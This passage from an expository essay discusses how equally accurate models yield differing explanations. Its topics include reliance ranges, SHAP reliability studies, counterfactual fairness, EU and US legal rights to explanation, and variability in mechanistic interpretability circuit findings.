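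The nearest counterfactual under the income-only model never changes savings. This accurately reflects the model, which ignores savings, but not the data, in which people with higher savings bring in more profit than others with the same income.

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that many disagreements about what makes a good explanation arise because it is unclear what is being explained. It could be a single decision, the whole model, or a pattern in the world that the model has picked up. Hancox-Li argues that an explanation of a pattern in the world should be robust, meaning that several at least partly independent methods lead to the same explanation.

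The argument comes from the philosophy of science. If several independent methods give the same result, all of them would have to be wrong for the result to be wrong, whereas an error in any step can spoil a result that rests on one method. If three independent methods are each unreliable 20% of the time, all three are unreliable at once only 0.8% of the time. But models trained on the same records are not independent in this way, because if the lender recorded savings badly, the error affects every model. Hancox-Li leaves open how far the members of a Rashomon set count as independent.

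It is also doubtful that variation between models is a fault. Models with different weights work differently, so accurate explanations of them should differ, and the lender used only one of them. Hancox-Li accepts this reasoning for experienced data scientists, who know that developers discard many other models. But a rejected applicant is likely to hear the explanation as a justification and expect it to rest on a real pattern among borrowers. Hancox-Li considers it a form of miseducation to give that person one explanation when a hundred equally good models would have supported others.

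In our example, this is a reason for the lender to say that its explanation concerns only its own model, though it doesn't make the explanation false. Developers checking that a model computes what they intended also need only explanations that are true to the model, but they need to know which patterns are real when they decide which data to collect next or how to combine features.

### The range of reliance

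*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, proposes replacing one model's answer with a range over the whole Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues first measure how much a single model relies on a feature. They scramble the feature by giving each person the value of someone else chosen at random. This removes its information about the outcome but leaves its overall distribution as it was. The model reliance of a model h is

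MR(h) = loss of h with the feature scrambled / loss of h on the original data

An MR(h) of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and an MR(h) of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(h) among all models in the Rashomon set R(ε).

In the profit example, the model with the true weights has a reliance on income of 1.50. Scrambling incomes adds 0.25 to its loss because the model no longer captures the effect of people's real incomes, and another 0.25 because it uses wrong ones. The income-only model's loss rises from 1.05 to 2.95, so its reliance is 2.81. A savings-only model also has a loss of 1.05, but its reliance on income is 1.00. The table shows the range over all linear models for this setting and two variations.

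| Correlation of income and savings | Tolerance ε | Reliance of the best model on income | Range over all good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.00 to 2.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.0125 | 1.50 | 1.14 to 2.07 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.26 to 1.69 |

If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies on it much, and a developer can drop it with little loss in performance. With a correlation of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, neither condition is met, although looking only at the best model would suggest that income clearly matters.

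Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles income only among people with the same savings. It measures how much a model relies on information in income that savings don't provide. In the same setting, the range shrinks from 1.00–2.81 to 1.00–1.18, so no good model relies much on that extra information. The conditional version is harder to estimate because few people in real data match exactly on all other features.

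Fisher and colleagues used the unconditional range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool they could not inspect, which scores the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. They took the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and considered a flexible class of models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They included models with a loss up to about 10% above that of a reference model. Across these models, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, the number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

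Every good model in this sample therefore relied more on age and criminal record than on race and sex. The conclusion is less secure for defendants in general, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.62 to 3.96 for age and criminal record, 1.00 to 1.73 for race and sex). To apply the ranges to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that their class of models contains a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. The ranges describe what predicts a COMPAS score, which may differ from what leads people to reoffend.

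### Clouds, distributions and partial orders

Looking at each feature's range separately can hide the fact that one feature can substitute for another. With a correlation of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, savings have the same range as income, and a good model can ignore either one. But a model that ignored both would have an error of 1.95, which would put it far outside the Rashomon set, so every model in the set must use at least one of them.

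The variable importance cloud, which Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019, keeps this information. Each good model is one point in the cloud, and the point's coordinates are the importance of each feature to that model. In our example, the point (1.00, 2.81) represents the savings-only model, (1.50, 1.50) the best model and (2.81, 1.00) the income-only model. Dong and Rudin found a similar trade-off in data on reoffending. According to Hancox-Li, the good models that relied more on race relied less on criminal history.

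The original cloud does not work directly with Shapley values, which many analysts already use. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) therefore built a version that pools Shapley values across good models. On criminal justice data and electronic medical records, it gave information that analysing the final model alone would miss.

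The range of reliance can also shift when the data change slightly. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2023) reports that this range and the size of the Rashomon set are both unstable across bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the records. It proposes using a distribution of importance values instead. As *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the method, the analyst draws many bootstrap samples, finds the Rashomon set for each, and collects the feature's importance across all of these sets.

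The analyst can summarize this distribution by its average or by the interval that contains the middle half of the values. A single unusual model can determine the end of a range, but it has little effect on these summaries. The conclusion is weaker, though, because "savings matter in most good models" allows exceptions. In complex simulations, Donnelly and colleagues recovered the correct ranking of features where other methods failed. They also used the method to look for important genes.

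Another option, which Laberge and colleagues developed, is to report only the comparisons between features on which all good models agree. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others open. A simulation by Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, can illustrate it. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from the rule

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

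and trained several models that all predicted the scores with low error. The table gives the average size of each feature's Shapley value.

| Model | Inquiries | History | Utilisation | Delinquencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 37.5 | 31.25 | 25 | 24 |
| Random forest | 35.8 | 29.6 | 24 | 22.4 |
| Support vector machine | 35.6 | 27.7 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 36.5 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 |
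| Convolutional network | 37.8 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| Recurrent network | 41.8 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 22.1 |

All five models rank inquiries first and history second. Three rank utilisation above delinquencies, and two rank it below. The partial order therefore ranks every pair of features except utilisation and delinquencies. Li uses the table to show that explanations of accurate models disagree. They do, but only about this one pair of the six, and its true values are the closest.

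### Explainers as evidence in business research

Many researchers skip such comparisons and treat the explanation of one model as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. Human coders classified the papers with help from a language model. In 42.5% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions from the explanations about the real outcome, such as which customers were more likely to leave. Among the 56 papers in leading journals, the figure was 16.1%.

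To test whether such conclusions tend to be right, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 records each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of curved effects and interactions. For each data set they chose the best of several types of model and compared its explanations with the true rule in two ways:

- **Direction alignment** is how often the explanation and the true outcome move the same way when one feature changes.
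- **Strength alignment** is the rank correlation between the explainer's ranking of the features and their true ranking.

Both measures were high on average but much lower on some data sets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5. LIME's direction alignment also fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing.

More accurate models generally had better explanations. An increase of five percentage points in accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment. But high accuracy did not guarantee good explanations. Wang and colleagues also compared the ten best models for each data set, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of each other. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one of these models and eleventh in another. Of the data's properties, correlation between features worsened alignment the most.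 Averaging SHAP explanations over the ten models improved their directions somewhat, but serious failures remained.

The true rule is unknown for real data, so Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that an analyst could observe. They measured how much the good models agreed in their explanations and in their predictions, then correlated this agreement with alignment across the data sets.

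| Explainer | What the models agree on | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

When good models rank the features alike, their ranking is more likely to be correct. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that they have the direction of each feature's effect right. This matters for advice, because a recommendation to save more depends on whether higher savings help or hurt, not on how highly savings rank.

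These tests were also easier for the explainers than most real data would be. The simulated outcomes came from the recorded features, so no hidden factor could make a useless feature look important.

### Tolerance, model class and search

A conclusion about "all good models" depends on which models count as good. In the profit example, cutting the tolerance ε from 0.05 to 0.0125 changes the conclusion from "some good models ignore income" to "every good model uses income". A researcher who wants to conclude that income matters could choose the smaller tolerance. Fisher and colleagues plot the limits on reliance against the loss, so readers can see how the conclusion changes with ε.

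Collecting more records would not narrow the ranges in the profit example, because the ranges already describe the whole population of borrowers. With few records, chance adds to the disagreement. *Can we Agree?* found that, on five public data sets, SHAP explanations of models trained on fewer than 128 records varied too much to support reliable conclusions.

The class of models also matters. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on two features in a partly curved way, then computed ranges using only linear models. The resulting 95% confidence intervals were meant to contain the true rule's reliance on the features. They did so up to moderate curvature, where intervals from single fitted models were already starting to fail. With stronger curvature, both methods failed. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.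 The added protection also required wider intervals, typically two to four times as wide as those from single models.

The way an analyst searches the set determines which error to expect. For linear models and some flexible regressions, Fisher and colleagues compute limits that no good model in the class can exceed on the given data. If the calculation is imprecise, the range comes out too wide. Training only a handful of models makes the range too narrow and leaves too many comparisons in the partial order, because each additional model can only widen the range or remove a comparison. In Li's simulation, inquiries lead history by only 2.4 points in the convolutional network, so a sixth accurate model might well reverse their order.

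Fisher and colleagues left open how to compute such limits for neural networks. The ellipsoid that Turbal and colleagues used to find robust counterfactuals could in principle also give limits on reliance, but those limits would not cover a network trained from a new seed.

Li approaches complex relationships differently, using large language models to write explanations in words. One agent writes an explanation, a second uses it to help predict outcomes, and a third revises the instructions to make the explanations and predictions consistent. This produces a set of explanations that are about equally useful for prediction, which Li then combines. In tests on customer churn, clinical survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform, the method predicted better than strong existing models. Words can also express conditions that a single score cannot, such as a feature mattering only for new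 customers. But a useful explanation in the set need not hold for every good model, so the method doesn't replace a range calculated across good models.

### Agreement is not causation

Even if every good model relies on a feature, changing that feature may not affect the outcome. For example, minivan ownership may help predict careful driving, but buying a minivan may not make someone drive more carefully.

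Fisher and colleagues prove that reliance reflects a causal effect under certain conditions. They consider the best possible prediction of an outcome from a yes-or-no treatment and the other recorded features. If the treatment is as good as random among people with the same other features, and both options occur among them, reliance on the treatment grows with the size of its average effect and with how much the effect varies between people. A treatment that helps some people and harms others can therefore be important for prediction even if its average effect is zero.

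For example, suppose a random half of borrowers take a budgeting course. The course adds 2 to the profit on a loan, and the other influences on profit have a combined variance of 1. Scrambling attendance then raises the best model's loss from 1 to 3, so its reliance on attendance is 3. Suppose instead that the course has no effect, but motivated people both take it and repay more. If the lender doesn't record motivation, the data can look exactly the same. The best model again has a reliance of 3, and if the tolerance for counting a model as good is small, every other good model must also rely heavily on attendance.

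The lender could use attendance to predict profit in both cases, but sending everyone on the course would raise profits only in the first. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They point to a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. With observational data, such estimates still assume no hidden common cause like the borrowers' motivation.

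## Can counterfactuals support claims of discrimination or satisfy a right to an explanation?

A rejected applicant may suspect that the bank would have approved them if they had belonged to another ethnic group. The scorer f uses only income and savings, so changing the applicant's recorded group cannot alter its decision. But ethnicity may have affected the applicant's income, for example because employers discriminate. Whether the suspicion is correct then depends on what the applicant would have earned in that case, which cannot be determined from f.

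Kusner, Loftus and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Let A be a protected attribute, such as ethnic group, and X the person's other features. A classifier's decision Ŷ is counterfactually fair to a person with A = a and X = x if, for every decision y and every other value a′,

P(Ŷ = y after do(A = a), given x and a) = P(Ŷ = y after do(A = a′), given x and a)

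An analyst can check this with the same three-step procedure as for recourse, changing A instead of taking an action.

### One scorer, two verdicts

Suppose A is 1 for the applicant's group and 0 for everyone else, and the group's incomes are on average 2 lower. In one causal graph, A influences income:

income = 6 − 2A + V

Savings are 0.5 × income + U, as before. The applicant at (4, 1) has V = 0 and U = −1. In the other group they would have had an income of 6 and savings of 2, for a total of 8, and f would have approved them. By this definition f is unfair to the applicant.

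In a second graph, the region where a person's grandparents lived influences both their ethnic group and their income, and no arrow runs from A to income. If the bank does not record the region, its data can fit both graphs equally well. Under this second graph, changing A leaves the applicant at (4, 1), so f rejects them either way and the same scorer is fair.

The table shows the applicant's score now and the score they would have had in the other group.

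| Scorer | A influences income | A does not influence income |
|---|---|---|
| f | 5, would be 8 | 5, would be 5 |
| f plus 3 points if A = 1 | 8, would be 8 | 8, would be 5 |
| Savings minus half of income | −1, would be −1 | −1, would be −1 |

The second scorer corrects exactly for the disadvantage in the first graph, but in the second graph it raises people's scores just for belonging to a group. The third is fair under both graphs, because A does not affect how much people save relative to their income. Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier is always counterfactually fair if it uses only quantities that A does not influence, directly or indirectly. But no lender would want this scorer, since it gives people lower scores for earning more.

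Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) that a classifier should be approximately fair under several candidate causal models at once. This resembles requiring advice to work under every possible causal graph, and it can be demanding for the same reason.

The parties can sometimes disagree about the causal model and still agree on the verdict. If belonging to the group lowers income by c, the applicant's total in the other group would be 5 + 1.5c, and the decision would change only if c is at least 1.33. An expert doesn't need to know c exactly if they are confident that it is well above 1.33, or confident that it is well below. However, the calculation also assumes that the applicant's noise terms would stay the same, which even perfect experiments could not confirm.

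People can also accept the graph and reject the criterion. If A influences income, the criterion requires the scorer to treat the applicant, who has 4 and 1, like someone in the other group with 6 and 2 and the same noise terms. This stops the lender from passing on a disadvantage that others created, but the applicant would have to repay the loan from an income of 4. Some later definitions count only certain causal paths from A as unfair, so someone has to decide, on legal or moral grounds, whether the path through income is one of them.

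### Can anyone intervene on race?

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. Nobody can assign a person a different race, so on this view "the effect of race on income" has no clear meaning, and neither does do(A = 0) where A is race.

One reply is to intervene on what a decision-maker perceives. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls for interviews than those with black-sounding names. The intervention is clear, but it captures only how employers respond to the name, not how race might have shaped a real applicant's education or earlier career.

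Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, replies that an intervention is well defined within a model even if nobody can carry it out. This makes it possible to calculate the effect of changing a person's race, but it doesn't settle what the result describes. Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects that race cannot be changed while the rest of a person's life stays the same, because social treatment and history are part of what race is. If that is right, a better causal graph would not help, and a court would instead need to ask whether the lender's treatment of the group is justified.

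Changing only the recorded race in a model's input avoids most of this dispute, because it is a real intervention on the model and requires no causal graph. An auditor could use this test to check whether the law student's counterfactual needed the change of race. But f passes every such test, even where it rejects one group far more often than another. Evidence of that kind of disadvantage comes from comparing groups, and a single applicant's counterfactual adds little.

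### What the European Union requires

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is now the main ruling on whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her uncreditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. The information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good.

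The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. For a credit profile like hers, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not require it.

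The ruling has several consequences for the applicant at (4, 1), if we read it literally:

- The bank has to explain f, because f made the decision. What g would have done is irrelevant.
- (5, 2) correctly describes a variation that would have changed the result. The robust counterfactual (5, 2.5), given alone, would overstate how much more the applicant needed to have saved.
- "With an income of 5.33 you would have been approved" is misleading. It is true only if savings also rise to 1.67, as the causal model predicts. With savings still at 1, f would have rejected the applicant.
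- The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The counterfactual (6, 1) doesn't mention savings, so the bank would probably have to add that f uses them.

The Court interpreted the right in light of its purpose, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A company cannot cite trade secrets to refuse all information. It must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. That could give an authority enough access to detect cherry-picked explanations, though the Court did not specify which of several true counterfactuals a company should choose.

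The EU's AI Act adds a second right in *Article 86*, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including the credit scoring systems for individuals listed in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". A counterfactual might convey some of those elements, but it would not show whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply followed it.

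It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. When the European Union revised the Act in July, it left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. One could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. One could also argue that Article 86's reference to Annex III is enough for it to apply now.

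The revised Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender's existing credit-scoring system might therefore remain outside Article 86 after 2027, and it is unclear whether routine retraining would count as a significant design change.

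Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. It could matter most when a person makes the final decision with help from a score, because the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court narrowed this gap in GDPR coverage in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, when it treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants explanations under Article 86 to enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would require more than a vague list of factors.

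### Principal reasons in the United States

US credit law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, a lender that rejects an applicant must disclose the actual reasons and may not omit any principal reason. In practice lenders give at most four reasons. They need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so they can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

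The official interpretation of the rules suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Neither method involves finding the nearest approved input.

The two methods can give different main reasons. Suppose applicants who only just pass under f have an average income of 5.5 and average savings of 1.5, while the averages for all applicants are 5 and 3. The applicant at (4, 1) falls short of the first group's averages by 1.5 on income and 0.5 on savings, which makes income the main reason. Measured against all applicants, the shortfall is 1 on income and 2 on savings, so the main reason is savings.

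Principal reasons and counterfactuals also serve different purposes. Barocas and colleagues point out that searching for the easiest changes can hide a factor that weighed heavily against an applicant but is hard or impossible to change. The applicant might then believe they could control the outcome when it depended largely on something like race. A lender that disclosed only the change in (6, 1) would also leave out savings, which may have been a principal reason.

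### Assumptions that leave the lender to choose

Barocas and colleagues argue that both kinds of explanation are useful only under assumptions that lenders rarely state. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Someone whose income is too low might take a better-paid job, but that resets their length of employment, which the model may also use. If they wait for a pay rise in their current job, both features improve, and a smaller rise may be enough. An explanation that mentions only income gives them no reason to prefer waiting.

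Another assumption is that changes in different features can be compared using the training data. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations, and neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for that person.

Explanations also leave out the rest of people's lives. Someone may want a new job for its health insurance even though staying in their current one would help their credit application. The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two outcomes. The second assumption fails if a model favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. The third fails when interest rates vary, since a borrower who wants a low rate learns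 little from being told what would have got them an expensive loan.

A lender has to fill these gaps with its own judgement, and Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives explainers unchecked power. For example, the lender could choose the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable interest rate. To try to choose in the applicant's interest, it would need to know about their health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade their privacy.

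The argument seems right about the choice among true explanations. The power is more constrained than it was in 2019, at least in the EU, because a company that gives a false account of its procedure now violates the GDPR as the Court interprets it. Industry standards like those Hinns and colleagues recommend could limit the remaining discretion, especially if they also fixed the target outcome.

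### Is the choice of model unfair to the person?

An explanation can meet all these standards without revealing that the decision depended partly on which model happened to be chosen. The person with income 2 and savings 4.5, whom f rejects and g approves, has a right to learn how f works, but nothing in the Court's ruling entitles them to learn about g.

Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that researchers underestimate this problem by looking only at conflicting decisions. The choice of model can also determine whether a person has a feasible way to change the outcome. Our applicant at (4, 1) needs to move a distance of 1.41 under f and 1.80 under g, while someone at (1, 4) needs to move 1.41 under f but only 0.97 under g. Either choice of scorer favours one of these people, and because the scorers are equally accurate, accuracy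 gives the bank no reason to prefer one.

One might reply that every selection procedure has some arbitrary features, such as the exact pass mark in an exam, and that f at least applies the same rule to everybody. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman accept much of this. They think arbitrariness is wrong mainly when many institutions use the same arbitrary system and so shut the same people out everywhere. Suppose five lenders each have a 40% chance of rejecting someone. If their models err independently, all five reject that person about 1% of the time. If they share one model, all five reject that person 40% of the time. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose clients include over a third of the 100 largest US companies.

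Arbitrariness can also amount to discrimination. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which near-equivalent models disagreed more about some demographic groups than others. They argue that under Canadian law, greater arbitrariness for a protected group can count as an adverse impact, and so as a discriminatory employment practice. They are arguing for extending the law's protection, and they acknowledge a gap between current law and the problem. An auditor could at least measure this disparity, because the comparison requires only a set of good models and no causal graph.

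### A statement about the past or a promise

The duties in the GDPR, the AI Act and US credit law all concern a decision the institution has already made. None of them, as described here, requires a lender to approve a person who later makes the suggested changes. The applicant may not notice the difference, because an explanation of a past decision and a promise about a future one can be worded very similarly.

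| What the bank tells the applicant | What makes it true | Can a new model make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| "With income 5 and savings 2, we would have approved you." | f | No |
| "If your income had risen by 1.33, we would have approved you." | f and the effect of income on savings | No |
| "If you reach income 5 and savings 2, we will approve you." | The model in use at the next application | Yes, unless the bank honours its advice |

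According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a binding promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the lender has replaced its model.

This would move the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, which can spread it over many loans. Suppose a lender gains £500 on each loan that is repaid and loses £5,000 on each default, so that it breaks even when about 9% of borrowers default. If new data show that 12% of people at (5, 2) default, honouring the old advice costs the lender an average of £160 per loan. That may be a reasonable amount to lose to keep a promise to someone who has spent months saving. If people reach (5, 2) by borrowing from relatives and 30% of them default, the average loss rises to £1,150 per loan, and more borrowers end up with a debt they can't repay.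 Promising to honour advice is therefore much safer when the advice improves people's ability to repay.

To make a workable promise, the bank would also have to name the features that must stay the same, such as length of employment, and state the interest rate and an expiry date. The promise would need an exception for fraud, and probably for serious new debts. It could not override any legal requirement for the lender to check that the borrower can afford the loan.

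If counterfactuals were binding, lenders might give less useful explanations. A bank that has to honour (5, 2) could recommend (6, 3) to be safe, or give a vague reason such as "insufficient income", which would commit it to nothing. The law would therefore also have to require specific counterfactuals and limit the safety margin lenders could add. A more modest rule would let the lender keep its new model but require a person to review the application of anyone who had followed the old advice and been rejected again.

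## Do counterfactual claims about the inside of a neural network vary in the same way?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Much of their evidence consists of counterfactual claims such as "without this component, the network would have given a different answer". To test such a claim, they change the network's internal activity and observe the output. They often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they do this because many behaviours arise from components that work together across layers, so studying each component in isolation cannot explain them.

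### Changing a network from the inside

In ablation, a researcher replaces a component's activity with a value such as zero or the component's average. Activation patching takes the replacement from another input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network:

1. The clean run uses the original prompt, such as "Anna and Ben were in the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Anna". The researcher stores all the internal activity.
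2. The corrupted run uses a version of the prompt without the relevant information, for example with other names.
3. In the patched run, the researcher swaps one component's activity between the two runs and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

A component was necessary for the answer if putting its corrupted activity into the clean run spoils the answer, and sufficient if putting its clean activity into the corrupted run restores it.

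A patch is an intervention, do(component = value), in a causal model whose equations are the network's own. The researcher knows these equations exactly and can run the same input with and without the change. Nobody can do that with a loan applicant, so data cannot settle what a pay rise would have done for one person. This contrast with recourse is an inference from the two methods, not an argument that interpretability researchers make. Anyone with access to the network can measure the effect of a stated change, but the researcher still has to choose the change and decide what its effect shows about the network.

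### What replaces the missing activity

Suppose a tiny network computes the score f by adding the outputs of two internal units, one for income and one for savings. It approves an applicant at (5, 2). Whether it would still have approved the applicant "without the savings unit" depends on what replaces that unit.

| Replacement for the savings unit | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | Rejected |
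| Average savings of all applicants, 3 | 8 | Approved |
| Savings of the applicant at (4, 1) | 6 | Rejected |

All three results are correct, but they answer different questions.

The choice of replacement activity also affects conclusions about real networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how five language models from the Pythia family copy words from earlier in a prompt. They extracted circuits separately for rarer and more common words, and tested whether the connections found only for one group specifically helped that group. When they used activity from corrupted prompts as the replacement, these connections helped their own group slightly more than the others. When they used zeros or averages, the advantage practically disappeared. But zeros also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, so that test could easily have missed a small effect.

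Removing one component at a time can also hide causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that if two components are each sufficient for an answer, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Some networks also have backup components that become active only after another one fails. To find such causes, researchers have to remove components in combination, but GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, already has 10,296 pairs of heads. (Attention heads are the components that move information between words.)

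### The choice of units and method

A researcher can describe a circuit in terms of attention heads, single neurons or the connections between components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found circuits for individual inputs and measured how much of a circuit recurred across inputs for the same task. With one common method, the median share that recurred was 88.6% for large components but 3.9% for neurons. The claim that the same part of the network handles a task can therefore be true of large components and false of neurons.

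The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that shared only 23% of their combined components, while one method applied to two different tasks found circuits that shared 56%. A researcher who compares circuits from different methods could therefore easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act, describing which layers contribute most to the behaviour and how widely the contributions are spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements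 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

Part of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for randomly drawn circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information, but not enough to make the location reliable.

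Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, two circuits extracted for the same group of words shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections. Yet the circuits also worked for other groups of words, and in all but the smallest model, the connections common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search for a circuit picks one of many interchangeable ones.

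Mahale disputes that this explains the variation in GPT-2 small, because which prompts one circuit gets right barely predicts which ones another gets right. This objection is weakened by the accuracy of the circuits Mahale compared. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate size were right 51% of the time. Circuits of the most accurate size were right 95% of the time, so they could differ only in a few errors. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, and nearly all their circuits recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Both findings could therefore be right. Good circuits from one method may be interchangeable, while a wide range of settings also produces circuits that barely work.

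### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm could compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

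Méloux and colleagues enumerated the circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by this standard the network implements both.

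The totals overstate how many different algorithms fit, because Méloux and colleagues count explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons as incompatible. But they did find two different algorithms that fit perfectly.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates. Large language models learn many tasks, which might constrain them more, but they are also much larger than these networks.

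Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to change an output. Such an engineer is like an applicant who can use any of (6, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), though this comparison is an inference. But if each of two algorithms is supposed to be the one the network actually uses, they are harder to reconcile than those three counterfactuals. In the experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out.

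### Matching an algorithm to a network

The search for algorithms in the XOR network draws on causal abstraction, a framework in which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions. For the sentence about Anna and Ben, the algorithm might have an internal variable that records whether the giver's name came first or second. A researcher replaces this variable's value with its value from another sentence, works out the algorithm's new answer, and then makes the matching swap inside the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

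The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible recoding of a layer's activity. They make the swap in the recoded values and convert the result back.

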